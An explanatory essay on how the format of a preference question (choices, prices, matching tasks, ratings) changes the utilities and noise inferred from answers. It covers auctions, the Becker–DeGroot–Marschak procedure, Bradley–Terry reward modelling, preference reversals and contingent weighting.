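# How the response format changes the utilities and the noise inferred from human preference data

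## How choices, prices, matches and ratings are turned into utilities

Preference elicitation is the practice of asking people questions to learn how much they value things. Economists and psychologists use it to study preferences about gambles, consumer goods and public policies. AI developers use it to collect human judgements of chatbot answers, which they then use to train a reward model, a model that scores a system's outputs. The response format is the kind of answer a person is asked to give, such as a choice between two things, a price, a missing value to fill in, or a rating on a scale. In experiments the format often makes a large difference, although in theory it should make none, because the person brings the same preferences to every question. Some of the difference is bias, a systematic gap between the stated answer and the underlying value, and some is noise, the random scatter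 of a person's answers around their own average answer. Separating bias from noise requires a model of how people arrive at their answers, and a single gamble is enough to build such a model.

### One gamble, six questions

The gamble is a 50% chance of £40 and otherwise nothing. Expected utility theory, the standard account of consistent choice under risk, assigns a utility to every sum of money and values a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. The zero and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as with temperature, so we can set $u(0)=0$ and $u(40)=1$. The gamble then has a utility of 0.5 for everybody, and people can differ only in which sure sum also has a utility of 0.5. That sum, which is worth as much to them as the gamble, is called the certainty equivalent.

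Hey, Morone and Schmidt (2007), in *Noise and Bias in Eliciting Preferences*, put several response formats to the same people and used a one-parameter utility function that keeps the arithmetic easy:

$$u(x) = (x/40)^r$$

The certainty equivalent $c$ solves $(c/40)^r = 0.5$, which gives $c = 40 \times 0.5^{1/r}$. Someone with $r=1$ is risk-neutral and has a certainty equivalent of £20, the average winnings. At $r=0.5$ it is £10, so this person would give up half the average winnings to avoid the risk. At $r=2$ it is about £28.

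We assume for now that Ruth, a hypothetical person with $r=0.5$, makes no errors. The table lists her answers in six formats and what an analyst who does not know $r$ could infer from each.

| Format | Question | Ruth's answer | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary choice | The gamble, or £12 for certain? | £12 | $u(12) > 0.5$, so $r$ is below 0.58 |
| Bid | What is the most you would pay for the gamble? | £10 | $u(10) = 0.5$, if she looks at the gamble by itself |
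| Ask | You own the gamble. What is the least you would sell it for? | £10 | $u(10) = 0.5$ |
| Certainty equivalent | What sure sum is worth exactly as much? | £10 | $u(10) = 0.5$ |
| Matching task | What chance of winning £20 would be just as good? | 71% | $u(20) = 0.71$ |
| Rating | How attractive is it, from 1 to 7? | 5, say | Nothing, without a further assumption |

A binary choice yields an inequality. If Ruth also picks the gamble over a sure £8, then $r$ is above 0.43, and her two choices place it between 0.43 and 0.58. Bids, asks, certainty equivalents and matches are all valuations, which means they state an indifference value. A single error-free valuation determines $r$ exactly. Hey and colleagues observe that valuations therefore seem more informative than choices, which show the direction of a preference but not its size. This advantage is lost if valuations also contain too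 much extra error.

In Hey and colleagues' experiment, the winning bidder first received a stake equal to the gamble's top prize, here £40, and paid out of that. If Ruth counts the stake as part of her money, she compares a sure £40 with an even chance of £80 minus her bid or £40 minus her bid. With $r=0.5$ she breaks even at a bid of £17.50 (the two utilities are then 1.25 and 0.75, which average to 1). The estimation program in the paper's appendix treats bids this way. Some of the gap between a person's bid and their ask can therefore follow from expected utility, and the analyst has to work out how much before calling the rest a bias or error.

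Ruth's rating supports an ordering but has no unit. If she gives another gamble a 3, she presumably likes it less. To turn her 5 into a utility, an analyst must assume where her cut-off between a 4 and a 5 lies, and whether her step from 4 to 5 is as large as her step from 5 to 6. Someone else with the same utilities may put the cut-offs elsewhere. Unlike a pricing question, the rating question also gives her no monetary reason to pick one number over another.

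### Why an honest price pays best

People asked for a price tend to haggle, so experimenters use payment rules under which haggling costs money. In a second-price sealed-bid auction, everyone writes down one bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Vickrey (1961), in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, explained why a bidder then does best to bid the full amount the gamble is worth to her. Her bid determines only whether she wins, because someone else's bid sets the price.

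Suppose Ruth values the gamble at £10 but lowers her bid to £7. If the best rival bid is below £7, she wins and pays the same as if she had bid £10. If it is above £10, she loses with either bid. But if it is £8, she misses the chance to buy the gamble for £8. If she bids £13 instead, the result changes only when the best rival bid is between £10 and £13, and then she wins but pays more than the gamble is worth to her. The argument requires that bidders do not collude, but Ruth does not have to guess what anyone else will do.

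In an ordinary sealed-bid auction, by contrast, the winner pays her own bid. For risk-neutral bidders whose values come from the same uniform distribution starting at zero, Vickrey shows that each should bid a fraction $(N-1)/N$ of her value, where $N$ is the number of bidders, so half with two bidders and four fifths with five. A person who keeps bidding this way in a second-price auction will bid too low every time. Hey and colleagues remark that some subjects deliberately and consistently underbid even after a careful explanation, and they attribute this partly to people mistaking the question for a strategic game.

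For selling, the rule turns round: the person with the lowest ask sells, and receives the second-lowest ask. (Hey and colleagues describe the payout the other way about, with the lowest asker keeping the gamble and the others receiving the second-lowest offer. Under that rule it would pay to ask too much, so this is presumably a slip in the write-up.)

The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure (Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, 1964, *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method*) uses a random number and needs no rivals. In the version that Hey and colleagues used, Ruth states her certainty equivalent and the experimenter then draws a sum between zero and the gamble's top prize. If the sum is at least as high as her number, she receives the sum. If it is lower, she plays the gamble. Suppose she says £14 when her true certainty equivalent is £10. Draws below £10 or above £14 lead to the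 same result as an honest answer, but if the draw is £12, she gets a gamble worth £10 to her instead of £12 in cash. If she says £6, a draw of £8 gives her £8 instead of a gamble she values at £10.

This incentive is weak. If every sum from zero to £40 is equally likely, overstating by £4 changes the outcome one time in ten and then costs £2 on average, so the expected cost is 20p. Overstating by £1 has an expected cost of little more than a penny. Hey and colleagues also paid each person for only one question out of all those in five sessions, which reduces the expected cost further. The honest answer is still the best one, so the procedure removes a motive for bias, but the penalty for small errors is too low to reduce noise much. The procedure may not even prevent bias, since people who find the rules too complicated may fall back on a biased rule of thumb, a possibility the paper also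 raises.

### Value, bias and noise

Becker and colleagues open their paper with the difficulty that a person's utility function is almost impossible to measure directly. Theorists had responded with stochastic models, which give the probability of a choice and do not try to predict the choice itself. For stated prices the usual model of this kind is a sum:

$$\text{answer} = \text{underlying value} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

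The noise averages zero and has a standard deviation $s$. Both the bias and $s$ may differ between formats. Hey and colleagues assume normally distributed noise and a linear bias, $V = a + bv$, where $v$ is the reported valuation and $V$ the true one. If $a=0$ and $b=1$, there is no bias. If $a=4$ and $b=1$, every report is £4 too low, so Ruth writes £6 for a gamble worth £10 to her.

Averaging repeated answers reduces the noise but not the bias. If $s$ is £4, the average of 16 independent bids from Ruth has a standard deviation of £1, but the £4 shortfall is unchanged. Statisticians often combine the two errors in the mean squared error, which is the square of the bias plus the square of $s$. A format with no bias and an $s$ of £4 has a mean squared error of 16. A format with a bias of £5 and an $s$ of £1 has a mean squared error of 26, even though its answers vary less.

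Nobody observes the underlying value. If the analyst subtracts Ruth's average bid from her average ask and allows for any gap that expected utility predicts, what remains is the difference between two biases, and collecting more bids and asks will not reveal either one separately. The analyst therefore has to assume that one format is unbiased. Hey and colleagues choose binary choice because they find it hard to imagine people favouring whatever is on the left or the right, and because a person who will actually play the gamble she picks has no obvious motive to misreport. It is reasonable to rule out a bias towards one side of the screen, but choices could also be systematically biased towards whichever option looks safer. Under their assumption, that bias would be mistaken for a real preference in the utility function, or for bias in the prices.

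### From values to choice probabilities

In a binary choice, noise shows up as inconsistency. Suppose gamble A is worth £12 to Ruth and gamble B £10, and she misjudges the difference by a random amount $\varepsilon$. She picks A whenever $V_A - V_B + \varepsilon$ is above zero. If $\varepsilon$ is normal with standard deviation $s$, the probability of that is

$$P(A) = \Phi\left(\frac{V_A - V_B}{s}\right)$$

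where $\Phi(t)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. This is the probit model. With $s$ at £4 the fraction is 0.5, and Ruth picks A 69% of the time. (Where people may also declare themselves indifferent, Hey and colleagues add a threshold: Ruth reports no preference when the difference she perceives is close enough to zero.) A bias that lifts both values equally drops out in the subtraction. A bias towards one option, such as the one on the left, does not, and adds a constant to the top of the fraction.

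The logistic curve has nearly the same shape as the normal one and is easier to handle:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(V_A - V_B)/k}}$$

Here $k$ plays the same role as $s$. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) describes one way to derive this formula, which is to give each option an independent error from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The difference between two such errors with the same spread follows a logistic distribution.

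Setting $k$ to 1 and writing scores $R$ in place of values gives the Bradley–Terry model, whose classic use is to rate players or teams from the results of their matches:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(R_A - R_B), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

In reward modelling, the "players" are two answers, A and B, to the same prompt, and the match result is a person's binary choice between them, called a pairwise comparison. A has a 50% chance of winning if the two scores are equal, 73% if its score is 1 point higher than B's, and 88% if it is 2 points higher.

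Reward modelling differs from rating competitors in a sport because each answer in a typical dataset appears in only one comparison. Sun and colleagues contrast this with a chatbot arena, where people vote on the answers of competing systems. In that arena, 130 systems met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each. Developers can't estimate a separate score for every answer from single comparisons, so they train a neural network to compute $R$ from the prompt and the answer, and rely on it to apply what it learns from one pair to others.

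Training adjusts the network so that the observed labels become as probable as possible. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, the loss given by Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, is

$$-\log \sigma\big(R(y^+) - R(y^-)\big)$$

which training averages over all the comparisons and minimises. Scoring both answers alike costs 0.69. A gap of 2 in the right direction costs 0.13, and the same gap in the wrong direction costs 2.13. If ten people compare the same two answers and seven prefer A, the average loss is lowest at a gap of $\log(7/3)$, about 0.85, where the model gives A a 70% chance. If all ten prefer A there is no lowest point. A wider gap always reduces the loss a little further, and only the limits of the network and the pull of other pairs keep the scores finite.

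Under the model, odds also multiply. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, then A must beat C at odds of 49 to 9, or about 84% of the time. Real labels may not follow this rule. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when they don't, the fit settles on the Bradley–Terry probabilities with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of mismatch between probability distributions) from the real ones, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. In an extreme case, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, and all three pairs are equally common. The best fit then gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, just as it would if people had no preference at all.

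### Why doubling both the difference and the noise changes nothing

In the probit and logistic formulas the difference in value appears only after division by the noise. The probit model gives these figures for Ruth:

| True difference in value | Noise $s$ | Chance of picking the better gamble |
|---|---|---|
| £2 | £4 | 69% |
| £4 | £8 | 69% |
| £2 | £8 | 60% |
| £1 | £4 | 60% |

Suppose a new way of presenting the gambles lowers Ruth's rate from 69% to 60%. It may have halved the difference between the two values, or it may have doubled her noise and left the values unchanged. Asking her a thousand more times would measure the 60% more precisely but would not show which change occurred.

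Bradley–Terry scores have this ambiguity. With $k$ fixed at 1, a score gap is a difference in value measured in units of noise. If careful and careless annotators label the same answers, a reward model trained on the careless labels will tend to give scores that are closer together than one trained on the careful labels, even though the answers differ just as much in quality. The zero is also arbitrary, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the gaps unchanged.

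Unlike with chatbot answers, the noise in choices between gambles can be estimated in pounds, because the experimenter knows every prize and probability and the assumed utility function uses a single parameter, $r$, for dozens of different pairs. The estimate depends on the assumed function being about right.

### Four things called stability

Pooled labels mix inconsistency within each annotator with differences between annotators. In Sun and colleagues' derivation of the Bradley–Terry model, each annotator is perfectly consistent, and the only randomness is in who does the labelling. They call an annotator's personal deviation a bias, but it acts as noise in the pooled data. A 70% preference for answer A therefore gives a fitted utility gap of 0.85 whether it comes from ten people who all waver or from seven who always pick A and three who always pick B.

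Calling a label stable can mean that the same person gives the same answer when asked again, or that different people agree. For a price, repeating an answer depends on the person's noise, but for a choice it also depends on the options. Ruth, who picks A 69% of the time, repeats her previous choice in only 57% of pairs of trials, and she would repeat it far more often if the gambles were further apart in value. Low agreement between people may be noise, or it may be that they want different things and nobody has made a mistake.

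People also call a label stable when it survives a change that should not matter, such as swapping the order of two answers. *Choices, Values, and Frames* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984) discusses how different descriptions of the same decision problem lead people to different preferences. A label can also be stable in that another format leads to the same conclusion. *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 2012, a reprint of their 1990 paper) explains that models of rational choice assume procedure invariance, meaning that equivalent ways of asking reveal the same preference. A bid out of a £40 stake and an ask with no stake are not quite equivalent, so this assumption does not strictly require them to agree.

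A label can pass several of these tests and still be biased. An annotator who always picks the left-hand answer gives the same labels every time if the order stays the same, and if one system's answers are always on the left, the reward model learns to score that system higher. Swapping the order would reveal this bias. Ruth's habit of shading every bid by £4 is harder to detect. She writes £6 today and £6 next month, other people with her tastes and habit also write £6, and shuffling the questions makes no difference. The discrepancy appears only when someone also offers her a choice between the gamble and a sure £8, and she picks the gamble. Experimenters have found conflicts between people's choices and their prices, but a conflict alone doesn't show which answer is wrong.

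## Preference reversals: gambles that people choose but price lower

The best-known conflict between choices and prices is the preference reversal, in which a person chooses one gamble over another but puts a higher price on the one they turned down. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, set out to produce such reversals. They had noticed in earlier work that people who choose between gambles, or rate how attractive a gamble is, go mainly by the probabilities, while people who name a price go mainly by the sums of money. So they built pairs in which one gamble offered a better chance of winning and the other offered a larger prize.

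Lichtenstein and Slovic called the gamble with a very good chance of a modest prize the P bet, and the gamble with a modest chance of a large prize the dollar bet, which they wrote with a dollar sign. Grether and Plott (1979), who were sceptical economists, used the pair below when they repeated the experiment in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*. Lichtenstein and Slovic had used the same pair earlier, with points in place of dollars.

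| | Win | Lose | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| P bet | \$4, with probability 35/36 | \$1, with probability 1/36 | (35 × 4 − 1 × 1)/36 = \$3.86 |
| Dollar bet | \$16, with probability 11/36 | \$1.50, with probability 25/36 | (11 × 16 − 25 × 1.50)/36 = \$3.85 |

The expected values are about a cent apart, so a risk-neutral person would hardly care which bet they played. Someone as averse to risk as Ruth should choose the P bet and ask a higher price for it. Someone who enjoys risk should favour the dollar bet in both tasks.

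### Three experiments with students

In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates judged bets without playing them. For each of 12 pairs, they picked the bet they would rather play and marked how strongly they preferred it. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets again one at a time. For each bet, they imagined owning a ticket to play it and stated the lowest price they would sell it for. Lichtenstein and Slovic report the results for six pairs that had no bets in common.

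The students chose the P bet 51% of the time but asked more for the dollar bet 88% of the time. Of the 173 students, 127 (73%) asked more for the dollar bet every time they had chosen the P bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the dollar bet but asking more for the P bet, was rare, and 83% of the students never made it. The students don't seem to have been indifferent between the bets. Their average strength of preference was 2.94 on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), and it was no lower for the choices they later contradicted.

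The choices predicted the prices poorly. After choosing the dollar bet, subjects asked a higher price for it than for the P bet 94% of the time, but they also did so 83% of the time after choosing the P bet. On average, they asked 7 cents less than the expected value for a P bet and \$3.56 more than the expected value for a dollar bet, although no bet in the experiment had an expected value of more than \$4.45.

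Two further experiments changed the conditions:

| Experiment | Subjects analysed | Prices | P choices followed by a higher price for the dollar bet | Dollar-bet choices followed by a higher price for the P bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 173 | Asks, imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| II | 66 | Bids, imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| III | 14 | Asks, real play | 56% | 11% |

The bids in Experiment II were lower than the asks in Experiment I. They averaged 4 cents below expected value for dollar bets and 44 cents below for P bets. Reversals were also fewer and less concentrated in one direction. Expected utility theory does not explain this change in the reversals. It allows some reversals between choices and bids, because a bid comes out of the buyer's own money or stake, but none between choices and asks, and Lichtenstein and Slovic found more reversals with asks.

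In Experiment III the experimenter saw each man alone, explained at length why an honest price was in his interest, and went through every pair and every bet with him three times. On the third round he reminded the man of his earlier answers and asked for a final, binding one. A roulette wheel supplied the random offers for a Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, and the men then played the bets for up to \$8. Only the final answers counted. Eleven of the 14 men still reversed a preference at least once.

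The experimenter then tried to persuade these eleven men to change their answers. Suppose a man prices the dollar bet at \$5 and the P bet at \$3.50 but would rather play the P bet. He should be willing to buy the dollar bet for \$5, swap it for the P bet, and sell the P bet back for \$3.50. He has then lost \$1.50 without playing either bet, and the experimenter can repeat the trades. Six of the men changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did after hearing about this "money pump". The other two refused and insisted that their answers reflected how they felt about the bets.

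### Can random error explain it?

People who waver will sometimes reverse by accident, so Lichtenstein and Slovic worked out what accidents alone would look like. Let $p$ be the probability that someone truly prefers the P bet, in both tasks. Let $r$ be the probability of reporting the wrong choice, and $s$ the probability of putting the two prices in the wrong order. A person can then choose the P bet and price the dollar bet higher in two ways: by preferring the P bet and slipping in the pricing, or by preferring the dollar bet and slipping in the choice. The total probability is

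$$p(1-r)s + (1-p)r(1-s)$$

The other three combinations of answers have similar formulas. Solving the equations with the observed shares gives values of $p(1-p)$ between 0.27 and 0.32 for the three experiments. But $p(1-p)$ cannot exceed 0.25, so no values of $p$, $r$ and $s$ fit the data. The nearest possible case is $p=0.5$, where the two kinds of reversal should be equally common, but in Experiment I they made up 42.5% and 3.1% of all responses.

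This rejects one model of noise, in which people are equally likely to make a mistake whichever bet they prefer. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, argue that under looser assumptions, stable preferences can also produce more reversals in one direction than the other. The average asking prices in Experiment I are harder to explain by noise. Errors that average zero would not raise the average asking price for dollar bets \$3.56 above expected value. The students also chose the P bet half the time, which fits poorly with a real taste for risk.

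### Economists try to make the reversals disappear

Grether and Plott wrote that they had designed their experiments "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, recounts that they started from thirteen criticisms and possible artefacts. They offered special incentives because subjects may not take much trouble over imaginary questions. They controlled for the order of the tasks and for income effects, since someone who has already won money may feel freer to gamble by the time the pricing starts. People who find both bets equally good may take the P bet by default if they have to pick one, so subjects were allowed to declare indifference. The word "sell" may tempt people to haggle, so Grether and Plott tested for strategic pricing. They also considered that subjects might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists.

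The reversals persisted despite all of this. Grether and Plott observed them more often with real incentives than without, but that comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. The usual measure is the share of people choosing the P bet who put a higher price on the dollar bet. If real incentives lead more people to prefer the dollar bet, a larger share of the remaining P choices will be mistakes by people who prefer the dollar bet. When those people then price the bets according to their preference, their mistakes count as reversals.

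The effect also persisted when people gambled with their own money in a casino. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1973), Lichtenstein and Slovic offered patrons of the Four Queens in Las Vegas bets in chips. In one pair, the P bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 chance in 12 of losing 24. The dollar bet gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 chances in 12 of losing 5. Both have an expected value of 9 chips, or \$2.25. Patrons chose the two bets about equally often, but they set a higher asking price on the dollar bet 88% of the time. Those who had chosen the P bet did so 87% of the time, so for this pair, knowing someone's choice barely helped predict which bet they would price higher.

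Later economists raised the stakes or put the money on a desk in front of the subject. Reilly did the latter in 1982 and found a somewhat lower rate of reversal, but conceded that the phenomenon was real. Others defended expected utility theory's central assumptions by questioning the payment rule, the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, in which a random draw turns a stated price into a new gamble. Naming one's certainty equivalent is sure to be the best answer only for someone who satisfies the independence axiom, which says that mixing two options with the same third option should not change which of them a person prefers. Holt and, separately, Karni and Safra showed that people who violate this axiom could appear to reverse while still having transitive preferences. This is a good objection to experiments that paid people by this rule, but it doesn't apply to the 1971 students, who named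 imaginary prices and had the highest rate of reversal.

Markets with repeated rounds, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency finally reduced preference reversals. Slovic says that the experiments in Chu and Chu (1990) and in Cox and Grether's *The preference reversal phenomenon* (1996) eradicated them, while Collins and James (2015) say more cautiously that Cox and Grether reduced their incidence. Either way, people learned to be consistent only under conditions that ordinary surveys and experiments don't provide.

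### Intransitive preferences or wrong prices

A reversal can arise in two ways. The person's preferences may be intransitive, in which case the prices could be accurate. Or the preferences may be transitive, but one or both prices may not match what the person would choose. In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found a way to tell these apart by adding a sure sum of money as a third option alongside the two bets.

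Suppose that Ruth has chosen the P bet over the dollar bet but priced the P bet at \$3.50 and the dollar bet at \$5. The experimenters have fixed a sure sum in advance, say \$4. They analyse only reversals in which the sum happens to lie between the two prices, as it does here. Ruth also makes two more choices, between \$4 and each bet. If her prices are right, she should take the \$4 over the P bet, which she says is worth only \$3.50, and the dollar bet over the \$4. Her actual answers give the diagnosis:

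| P bet or \$4? | Dollar bet or \$4? | Diagnosis | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$4 | Dollar bet | Intransitive preferences | 10% |
| \$4 | \$4 | Dollar bet overpriced | Nearly two thirds |
| P bet | Dollar bet | P bet underpriced | About a quarter, together with the row below |
| P bet | \$4 | Both | (see above) |

In the top row, both prices agree with her choices, but she prefers the P bet to the dollar bet, the dollar bet to \$4, and \$4 to the P bet. In the next row, she prices the dollar bet at \$5 but then chooses \$4 over it.

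Between 40% and 50% of the responses in the study were reversals, and 90% of those involved a price that disagreed with a choice. Bostic, Herrnstein and Luce reached similar conclusions in the same year with a somewhat different method. The exact shares are somewhat uncertain because each diagnosis rests on individual choices, and a mistake in one of them moves the reversal to a different row. Slovic points out that "overpriced" means only that the price is too high compared with the person's choice between the bet and cash, which may itself be biased.

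### Why money counts for more in a price

Lichtenstein and Slovic's first explanation for why people overprice the dollar bet in particular was that they start from the prize and adjust downwards, but not far enough. In the Grether and Plott pair, the P bet needs an adjustment of only 14 cents, from \$4 to \$3.86, while the dollar bet needs one of \$12.15. Someone who makes 90% of each adjustment overprices the P bet by about a cent and the dollar bet by about \$1.20. One of the 1971 subjects defended his price for a dollar bet by saying that it was less than half the prize. When the experimenter pointed out that his chance of winning was 7 in 36, he admitted that he hadn't been thinking about the odds.

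Slovic, Griffin and Tversky generalized this in 1990 into the hypothesis of scale compatibility, which holds that an attribute gets more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. People can easily relate a prize in dollars to a price in dollars, but they have to convert a probability first, which takes effort and introduces error. Asking for a price also draws their attention to the money.

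They tested this by replacing the cash prizes in some pairs with prizes such as a week's pass to all the cinemas in town or a dinner for two. If reversals occur because prices and prizes are both in dollars, these pairs should produce fewer of them. The rate fell substantially, from 41% to 24%, but more than half of the reversals remained. Some of these may come from the prominence effect, a tendency for the more important attribute to weigh more in choices than in matching tasks.

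Compatibility should also matter when there is no risk. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman offered people \$1,600 in a year and a half or \$2,500 in five years. In a direct choice, 74% took the earlier payment. When asked for the smallest immediate sum they would accept in exchange for each, 75% put a higher price on the later one. Discount rates inferred from the choices would contradict those inferred from the prices. If utility is proportional to money, the two payments are equally good at a discount rate of 13.6% a year, so most of the choices imply a higher rate and most of the prices a lower one.

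In 1989, Schkade and Johnson measured attention with software that recorded how long people looked at probabilities and payoffs. People who reversed their preferences spent a larger share of their time on payoffs when pricing than when choosing, while those who did not reverse showed little difference. A second experiment compared prices with ratings of attractiveness and again found many reversals. People in that experiment seemed to start from the payoff when pricing and from the probability when rating, so ratings have their own bias and are not a neutral check on prices.

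In about a quarter of the 1990 reversals, people priced the P bet too low. The starting-point explanation doesn't fit this well, because starting from the prize and adjusting too little should make every price too high. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) offers a different explanation, in which difficult trade-offs pull valuations towards the centre of a range but don't distort direct choices. For example, suppose each price moves 10% of the way towards the midpoint between the bet's best and worst outcomes. The midpoint is \$1.50 for the P bet and \$7.25 for the dollar bet, so the P bet's price falls from \$3.86 to \$3.62 and the dollar bet's price rises from \$3.85 to \$4.19. Shubatt and Yang report that they could make preference reversals disappear by changing the trade-offs people faced.

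### Does the question measure a preference or create it?

According to O'Donoghue and colleagues, many psychologists conclude from preference reversals that people had no stable preference to begin with, while many economists conclude that the preference is stable and at least one format mismeasures it. Some of those economists treat choices as the most reliable measure.

Slovic defends the first reading. On this view, people work out the value of an unfamiliar gamble when asked, rather than looking it up in a master list. They use whatever method the question suggests, and different questions suggest different methods. Slovic illustrates this with an old joke in which a baseball umpire says of his calls, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Some of the 1971 subjects described their answers this way. One explained that his assessment of the dollar bet changed when he saw it alone because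 he was no longer comparing it with anything.

Shubatt and Yang's model shows that the reversals don't require this conclusion, since a stable preference combined with a distorted price can also produce them. The market experiments don't settle the question either, because traders who become consistent may have learned to report a value they already had, or may have adopted a rule that stops them losing money.

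The disagreement affects how to infer a utility. If prices mismeasure a stable preference, each bet has one utility for a given person, and an analyst can infer it from choices or correct the prices for their bias. On this view, someone who chooses the P bet but asks \$5 for the dollar bet prefers the P bet, and the \$5 is too high. The correction still depends on choices being unbiased, which Hey and colleagues also assumed.

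If the question creates the preference, there is no single utility to recover. A utility inferred from asking prices may predict other asking prices, but there is no special reason to trust it to predict which bet the person will play. Averaging it with a utility inferred from choices yields a number that describes neither the prices nor the choices. Lichtenstein and Slovic warned in 1971 that utilities inferred from bids or choices were likely to vary with the response format. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic later concluded that people who design surveys to put a money value on the environment should help respondents work through the trade-offs one by one and build a value they can defend, because respondents don't already have a finished value for the survey to uncover.

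## Choice against matching: Tversky, Sattath and Slovic's paired problems

In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, a reprint of their 1988 paper, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (2012) found that problems without gambles produce a conflict similar to the one between choices and prices. This suggests that the conflict doesn't arise only because gambles are hard to price. Each problem offers two options that differ on two attributes, such as the casualties and the cost of a safety programme. One group chooses between the options, while another does a matching task in which one of the numbers is missing.

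### The road-safety problem

In the best-known problem, about 600 people a year die in traffic accidents in Israel, and the transport ministry is considering two programmes:

| Programme | Expected casualties per year | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| X | 500 | \$55 million |
| Y | 570 | \$12 million |

Programme X prevents 70 more casualties than Y and costs \$43 million more, or about \$614,000 for each additional casualty prevented. When people chose between the programmes, 67% chose X.

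The matching group saw a blank in place of the \$55 million. Someone who writes \$40 million thinks X at that price is as good as Y, so they should prefer Y when X costs \$55 million. Someone who writes \$70 million should prefer X. Only 4% of the matches favoured X. A ministry would therefore find a two-to-one majority for X, the safer programme, if it asked people to choose, but almost everyone against it if it asked them to match.

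Random error can't easily explain a gap this large. O'Donoghue and colleagues set a minimal condition for stable preferences with random errors: if a person favours an option more than half the time in one format, they must also favour it more than half the time in the other. If 4% of matches favour X, then at most 8% of people can favour it at least half the time when matching. Even if those 8% always chose X and everyone else chose it half the time, the share choosing X would be only 54%. Unless the samples were very unusual, at least one of the formats was biased or the two formats led people to form different preferences.

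A second problem asks people to hire a production engineer. Interviewers have scored two candidates on technical knowledge and human relations, using a scale from 40 (very weak) to 100 (superb), and the instructions state that technical knowledge is more important. Candidate X scored 86 on technical knowledge and 76 on human relations, and candidate Y scored 78 and 91. When asked to choose, 65% of people picked X, but only about a third of the matches favoured X. By the same arithmetic, stable preferences with random errors could push the choice share as high as 83%, so this result on its own doesn't rule out noise. However, the discrepancy went in the same direction across problems, which counts against noise. In a problem about benefit plans, for example, people gave an early payment more weight relative to a later one when they chose than when they matched.

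### Prominence and contingent weighting

Tversky and colleagues attributed these gaps to the prominence effect, the extra weight that the more important attribute gets in choices. A choice requires only a ranking, and the easiest choice to defend is the option that scores better on the most important attribute. Someone can pick programme X simply because lives matter more than money. To fill in the blank, they also have to decide how much money a prevented casualty is worth. Tversky and colleagues describe choice as more lexicographic than matching, meaning closer to the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

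The road-safety result probably overstates the effect of prominence. The matching group filled in a dollar amount, so scale compatibility would also have led them to give more weight to cost. In the hiring problem, both attributes use the same scale, so the units are less likely to explain the gap between choice and matching, which was about 30 percentage points, compared with 63 in the road-safety problem.

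The contingent-weighting model puts this into a formula. An option with values $x_1$ and $x_2$ on the two attributes has a utility in task $t$ of

$$U_t(x) = \alpha_t F(x_1) + \beta_t G(x_2)$$

where $t$ is either choice ($c$) or matching ($m$). The functions $F$ and $G$ convert each attribute into a subjective value and are the same in both tasks. Only the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ change, and only their ratio affects the order of the options. If the first attribute is the more important one, the prominence effect means that

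$$\frac{\alpha_c}{\beta_c} > \frac{\alpha_m}{\beta_m}$$

Suppose Ruth, from the earlier examples, subtracts one point for every million dollars a programme costs. She also subtracts one point for every casualty when she chooses, but only 0.4 of a point when she matches.

| Task | Utility of X | Utility of Y | Better programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | −500 − 55 = −555 | −570 − 12 = −582 | X, by 27 |
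| Matching | −200 − 55 = −255 | −228 − 12 = −240 | Y, by 15 |

In the matching task, she writes \$40 million for X, which gives it the same value as Y, since −200 − 40 = −240. An analyst would infer from her match that a prevented casualty is worth \$400,000 to her, but would infer \$1 million from the weights behind her choice. In practice, a single choice shows only that the value is above \$614,000.

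Her preference reverses because \$614,000 lies between those two figures. If her matching weight were 0.7, she would write \$61 million and still favour X, although her answers would depend on the format. The share of people who reverse therefore depends on the pair of options as well as on the size of the bias. A researcher who picks a pair in which most people clearly prefer one option may see no reversals, even though the utilities inferred from choice and matching are just as far apart.

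The model may also be too simple. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992), in *A Change-of-Process Theory for Contextual Effects and Preference Reversals*, asked for attractiveness ratings and buying prices for the same gambles. They also varied whether most of the gambles in the set had low or high expected values. This context affected the spacing of the answers but hardly changed the order of the gambles, whereas switching between ratings and prices did. Mellers and colleagues found the data inconsistent with contingent weighting and proposed that people change the process they use to judge a gamble. If this is right, an analyst can't convert ratings into prices just by adjusting two weights.

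### Filling in a sum or a probability

Two matching tasks can also disagree with each other. When a person matches a gamble with a sure sum, they can be asked to fill in either the sum or the chance of winning. Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, tested these two versions by using each person's first answer in a later question. For example, someone first names the sure sum that is as good as a 50% chance of £40. Later they are shown that sum and name the chance of winning £40 that would be as good. A consistent person answers 50%, whatever their attitude to risk. This holds even if they distort probabilities, provided they distort them in the same way both times.

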